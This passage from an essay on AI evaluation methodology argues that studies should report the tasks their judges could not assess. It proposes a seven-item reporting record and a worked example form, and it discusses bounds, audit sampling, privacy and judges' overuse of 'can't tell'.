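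Automatic collection saves effort, but it can't recover a count that nobody published. Reuel and colleagues deliberately excluded decisions that usually go unpublished, such as pilot runs and commitments made before a test. They leave these to preregistration, in which researchers file their plan before they have results.

Their own literature review is a good model for reporting exclusions. They found 748 candidate papers and kept 103 after reading titles and abstracts. They then removed 48 more: 24 were too narrow, 10 were too old, 7 were irrelevant, 6 were not research papers, and 1 was in Chinese, which the reviewers couldn't read. They gave the Chinese paper its own reason code, which amounts to "could not be judged". They also ran it through machine translation, which suggested it was too narrow anyway.

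In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of whether an AI model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. To earn full credit, a developer that used only part of a test must give the size of the full test and explain how it chose the items. It must also explain what it did with ambiguous questions. In one of the sample texts, the test's makers threw out five questions on which expert reviewers disagreed. In another, graders discussed their disagreements for 15 minutes and excluded the 7% of responses they still couldn't agree on.

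These rules cover test items that somebody wrote and then removed. The standard's summary checklist has no entry for tasks that the test's makers never included because nobody could grade them. This could matter a good deal in biology, because the unwritten know-how that a laboratory task requires may be hard to assess, as McCaslin and colleagues mention. A developer could therefore satisfy the whole checklist with a written test that leaves out most of that know-how.

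### A dataset with its losses counted

Such counts take little space to report, as *WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026) shows. This dataset paper presents a test of stereotypes about war veterans and people displaced within their own country. Each item has three sentences: a stereotype, one that counters it, and an unrelated one. The team started with 4,533 possible combinations of a claim and a description of a person or group. It selected 1,000 by a fixed rule, added 200 for comparisons, and had a language model write the sentences.

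| Step | Change | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| Items written | | 1,200 |
| Comparisons between occupations | −136 | 1,064 |
| Implausible items about older women veterans | −5 | 1,059 |
| Disputes over when someone served | −14 | 1,045 |
| Claims tied to local circumstances | −39 | 1,006 |
| Item for a newly added claim | +1 | 1,007 |

People reviewed the 1,059 items in two rounds. They flagged at least one sentence in 9.4% of the 2,622 first-round reviews and 21% of the 933 second-round reviews. The second figure was higher partly because that round included every item flagged in the first. Makovska and colleagues revised 284 of the released items in response to the reviews instead of dropping flagged items.

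The table doesn't list people being unable to judge an item as a reason. If some items had been too hard to judge, one more row would have been enough to report them.

### Seven things to record

The table below lists seven records that would have settled most of the open questions about the earlier cases. The last column gives the source of each recommendation. CONSORT and STARD are about patients, so applying them to tasks extends them beyond their original scope.

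| Record | Error it would expose | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| The starting list, with its source and date | A claim about all tasks that rests on a selected part | CONSORT, if available; STREAM, for shortened tests |
| A count at each stage: task choice, editing, skipping, later filtering | Several kinds of removal combined in one total, as with the Reddit posts | CONSORT and STARD, for patients; the four stages come from the cases |
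| A reason for each removal, with "could not be judged" kept apart from privacy, cost and poor quality | Unjudgeable work that looks like routine cleaning | CONSORT, for reasons in general; the separate code comes from the cases |
| The judges' background, what they saw, their time limit and their pay | A judge's limits mistaken for a property of the task | STREAM, for graders' background and the grading process; the rest comes from the cases |
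| Can't-tell responses, kept apart from ties, by task type and by method | A method that looks better because its failures are hard to judge | STARD, for unclear results; CONSORT, for counts by group |
| Edits to a task or its reward | A result for a changed task reported as a result for the original | STREAM, for changes to another team's test; reward edits come from the cases |
| Results with bounds or reweighting | A margin of error that ignores the missing tasks | CONSORT, for checking other assumptions; Manski, for bounds |

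Reason codes depend on the order in which a team applies its filters. Suppose 100 legal requests all contain private details, and none of the labelers knows any law. If the privacy filter runs first, it removes all 100, and the count for "could not be judged" is zero. The team should record the order of the filters or, better, allow more than one reason per task.

The medium can influence the work as well as the judging. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues told the AI agents which file formats the judges' viewer could open. This sensibly kept agents from handing in files that the judges could not examine, but an agent that would have done better work in another format had to adapt. Readers therefore need to know about the viewer to understand the result.

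### The form for a thousand tasks

The form below shows these records for the earlier example, in which a system attempted 1,000 tasks and judges could assess 690 of the results. The task totals and success rates come from that example, and the other details are invented.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Starting list | 1,000 requests, drawn at random from one month's requests to an office assistant: 600 routine, 400 hard |
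| Removed at task choice | 0 |
| Edited | 50 routine tasks, without the phone call to a customer |
| Skipped by the judge | 240: 10 routine, 230 hard |
| Removed by later filtering | 40: all hard |
| Lost in other ways | 30: 20 routine, 10 hard |
| Reasons | Too little time, 160; judge lacked knowledge, 80; judges disagreed, 40; computer fault, 30; privacy, 0 |
| Judges and medium | Office workers; text and files on one screen; 20 minutes per task; hourly pay |
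| Methods compared | None; one system |
| Judged successes | Routine, 456 of 570; hard, 48 of 120 |
| Success rate | 73.0% of judged tasks; 64.0% after reweighting by type; 50.4% to 81.4% of all tasks with no assumptions |
| Sentence for the abstract | "The system completed 73.0% of the 690 tasks our judges could assess, and between 50.4% and 81.4% of all 1,000." |

The last line is there so that people who read only the abstract learn about the exclusion too.

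When a study reports the reasons, readers can narrow the range themselves. A computer fault has nothing to do with the quality of the work, so the 30 tasks it affected probably succeeded about as often as judged tasks of the same type. That adds about 20 successes, 16 on routine tasks and 4 on hard ones, and narrows the range for all 1,000 tasks from 50.4%–81.4% to 52.4%–80.4%.

Readers who suspect that the missing results differ from the recorded ones can also calculate how much that would change the overall result. The CONSORT companion document gives the example of a hip trial in which researchers recalculated the result assuming that patients with missing scores had done up to 9 points worse than expected. In the example here, the reweighted rate of 64.0% drops by 3.1 percentage points for every 10 points by which the rate for unjudged tasks is lower than the rate for judged tasks of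 the same type. A 20-point difference would reduce it to 57.8%.

### Auditing a sample of the excluded tasks

A team can learn much more by putting a lot of effort into examining a few of the excluded tasks, which is equivalent to the random biopsies that Day and colleagues recommend.

Suppose the team picks 40 of the 280 unjudged hard tasks at random, has specialists spend three hours on each, and finds that 4 (10%) succeeded. If the same share applies to all 280, and the 30 unjudged routine tasks succeeded as often as the judged ones, the overall rate is 55.6%. With a sample of only 40, the true share among the 280 could plausibly be from 3% to 24%, which puts the overall rate between about 53.6% and 59.4%. This range is about 6 points wide, down from 31 before the sample was judged.

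The sample has to be random. If the specialists choose tasks that look interesting or manageable, their findings may not apply to the rest.

An audit can fail when the specialists can't judge the tasks either. If they can't judge 10 of the 40, they probably can't judge about 70 of the 280, which widens the range by up to 7 points. Even so, the team could then separate tasks that only its judges couldn't assess from tasks that its best available experts couldn't assess either.

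### When there is no complete list

The most serious objection to this is that many studies have no list of tasks to start from. Nobody has listed everything people might ask of a chatbot, let alone all the research AI systems might do one day.

Teams can often use an existing list of tasks or sample requests from real use. Mazeika and colleagues used Upwork's 64 categories of freelance work. A company with a chatbot can draw requests at random from a particular month, as the form does, and count how many its labelers skip. Readers can see what each source covers, though neither is complete. Upwork's list leaves out work that nobody hires freelancers for, and the sample may miss tasks that customers don't request because they assume a chatbot can't do them.

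A team with no usable list can write "unknown" on the first line and limit its claim to the tasks it tested. Readers can still learn from that entry that nobody can calculate a range for the wider set.

Preregistration reveals tasks that are dropped between the plan and the paper, but not those that a team rejects before writing the plan, such as the six-month engineering projects. A shared note with one line per rejected idea would record more of these, though it couldn't include tasks that nobody thought of. Khan and colleagues came close to such a note when they described in an appendix the datasets on which debate had failed.

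### Time and privacy

Long forms discourage people from filling them in. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a review of guidelines for medical AI, warns that the length of STARD-AI, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic AI, may put researchers off. McCaslin and colleagues note that AI companies write their reports on tight commercial schedules, and offer a three-page template to make the work easier.

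Most of the counts can come from the software that judges already use. The reviewers of WarBias worked in an application that recorded the time and position of each response and let them choose a reason when they flagged a sentence. If choosing a reason takes five seconds, doing so for 310 missing tasks would add about 26 minutes of work, while judging the other 690 could take up to 230 hours.

The audit takes the most time, at 120 hours for 40 tasks. Sampling 20 tasks instead would halve that time. If 2 of the 20 succeeded, the overall rate would plausibly lie between about 53% and 62%, still a far narrower range than without an audit.

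Publishing the excluded tasks could expose customers' private messages or a company's secrets. A team can avoid most of this risk by publishing only counts by reason and type of task, and merging categories so small that a reader could guess who sent a request. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private to stop developers from training on them, but they could still publish a list of excluded categories. When details are too sensitive even for a summary, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body, which then confirms in the developer's report that it has seen them. They propose this for information about weapons, but it would work equally well for a log of rejected customer requests.

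### Judges who say "can't tell" too often

Nakano and colleagues dropped the option to flag questions because they suspected it was overused. A tired or bored judge may well choose "can't tell" to avoid ten minutes of reading, and a study that accepts every such answer could lose a lot of usable data.

A better solution is to let judges say "can't tell" and then ask for their best guess. The team keeps both answers and can decide later whether to train on the guess. Stiennon and colleagues found that labels given with low confidence were still worth including, so these guesses may have some value. This recommendation is based on the cases and would still need to be tested.

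Researchers can also measure whether labelers overuse "can't tell" by mixing in items that other people have already judged without difficulty. A labeler who answers "can't tell" on 2% of these items and 30% of the others is probably using the option properly, but one who gives that answer on 30% of both is probably avoiding work. WarBias used a similar check on its second-round reviewers. About one in ten of the cards they saw had a planted error, and they caught 80% of these errors.

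Judges may also use the option too little. In some of WarBias's multiple-choice questions, the correct answer is "not enough information". Most of the reviewers' requests to rewrite questions concerned these, because the reviewers expected a definite answer. To check for this, researchers could include a few pairs of outputs with the decisive part removed. If judges still pick a winner on those pairs, they are probably guessing on some of the real ones too.
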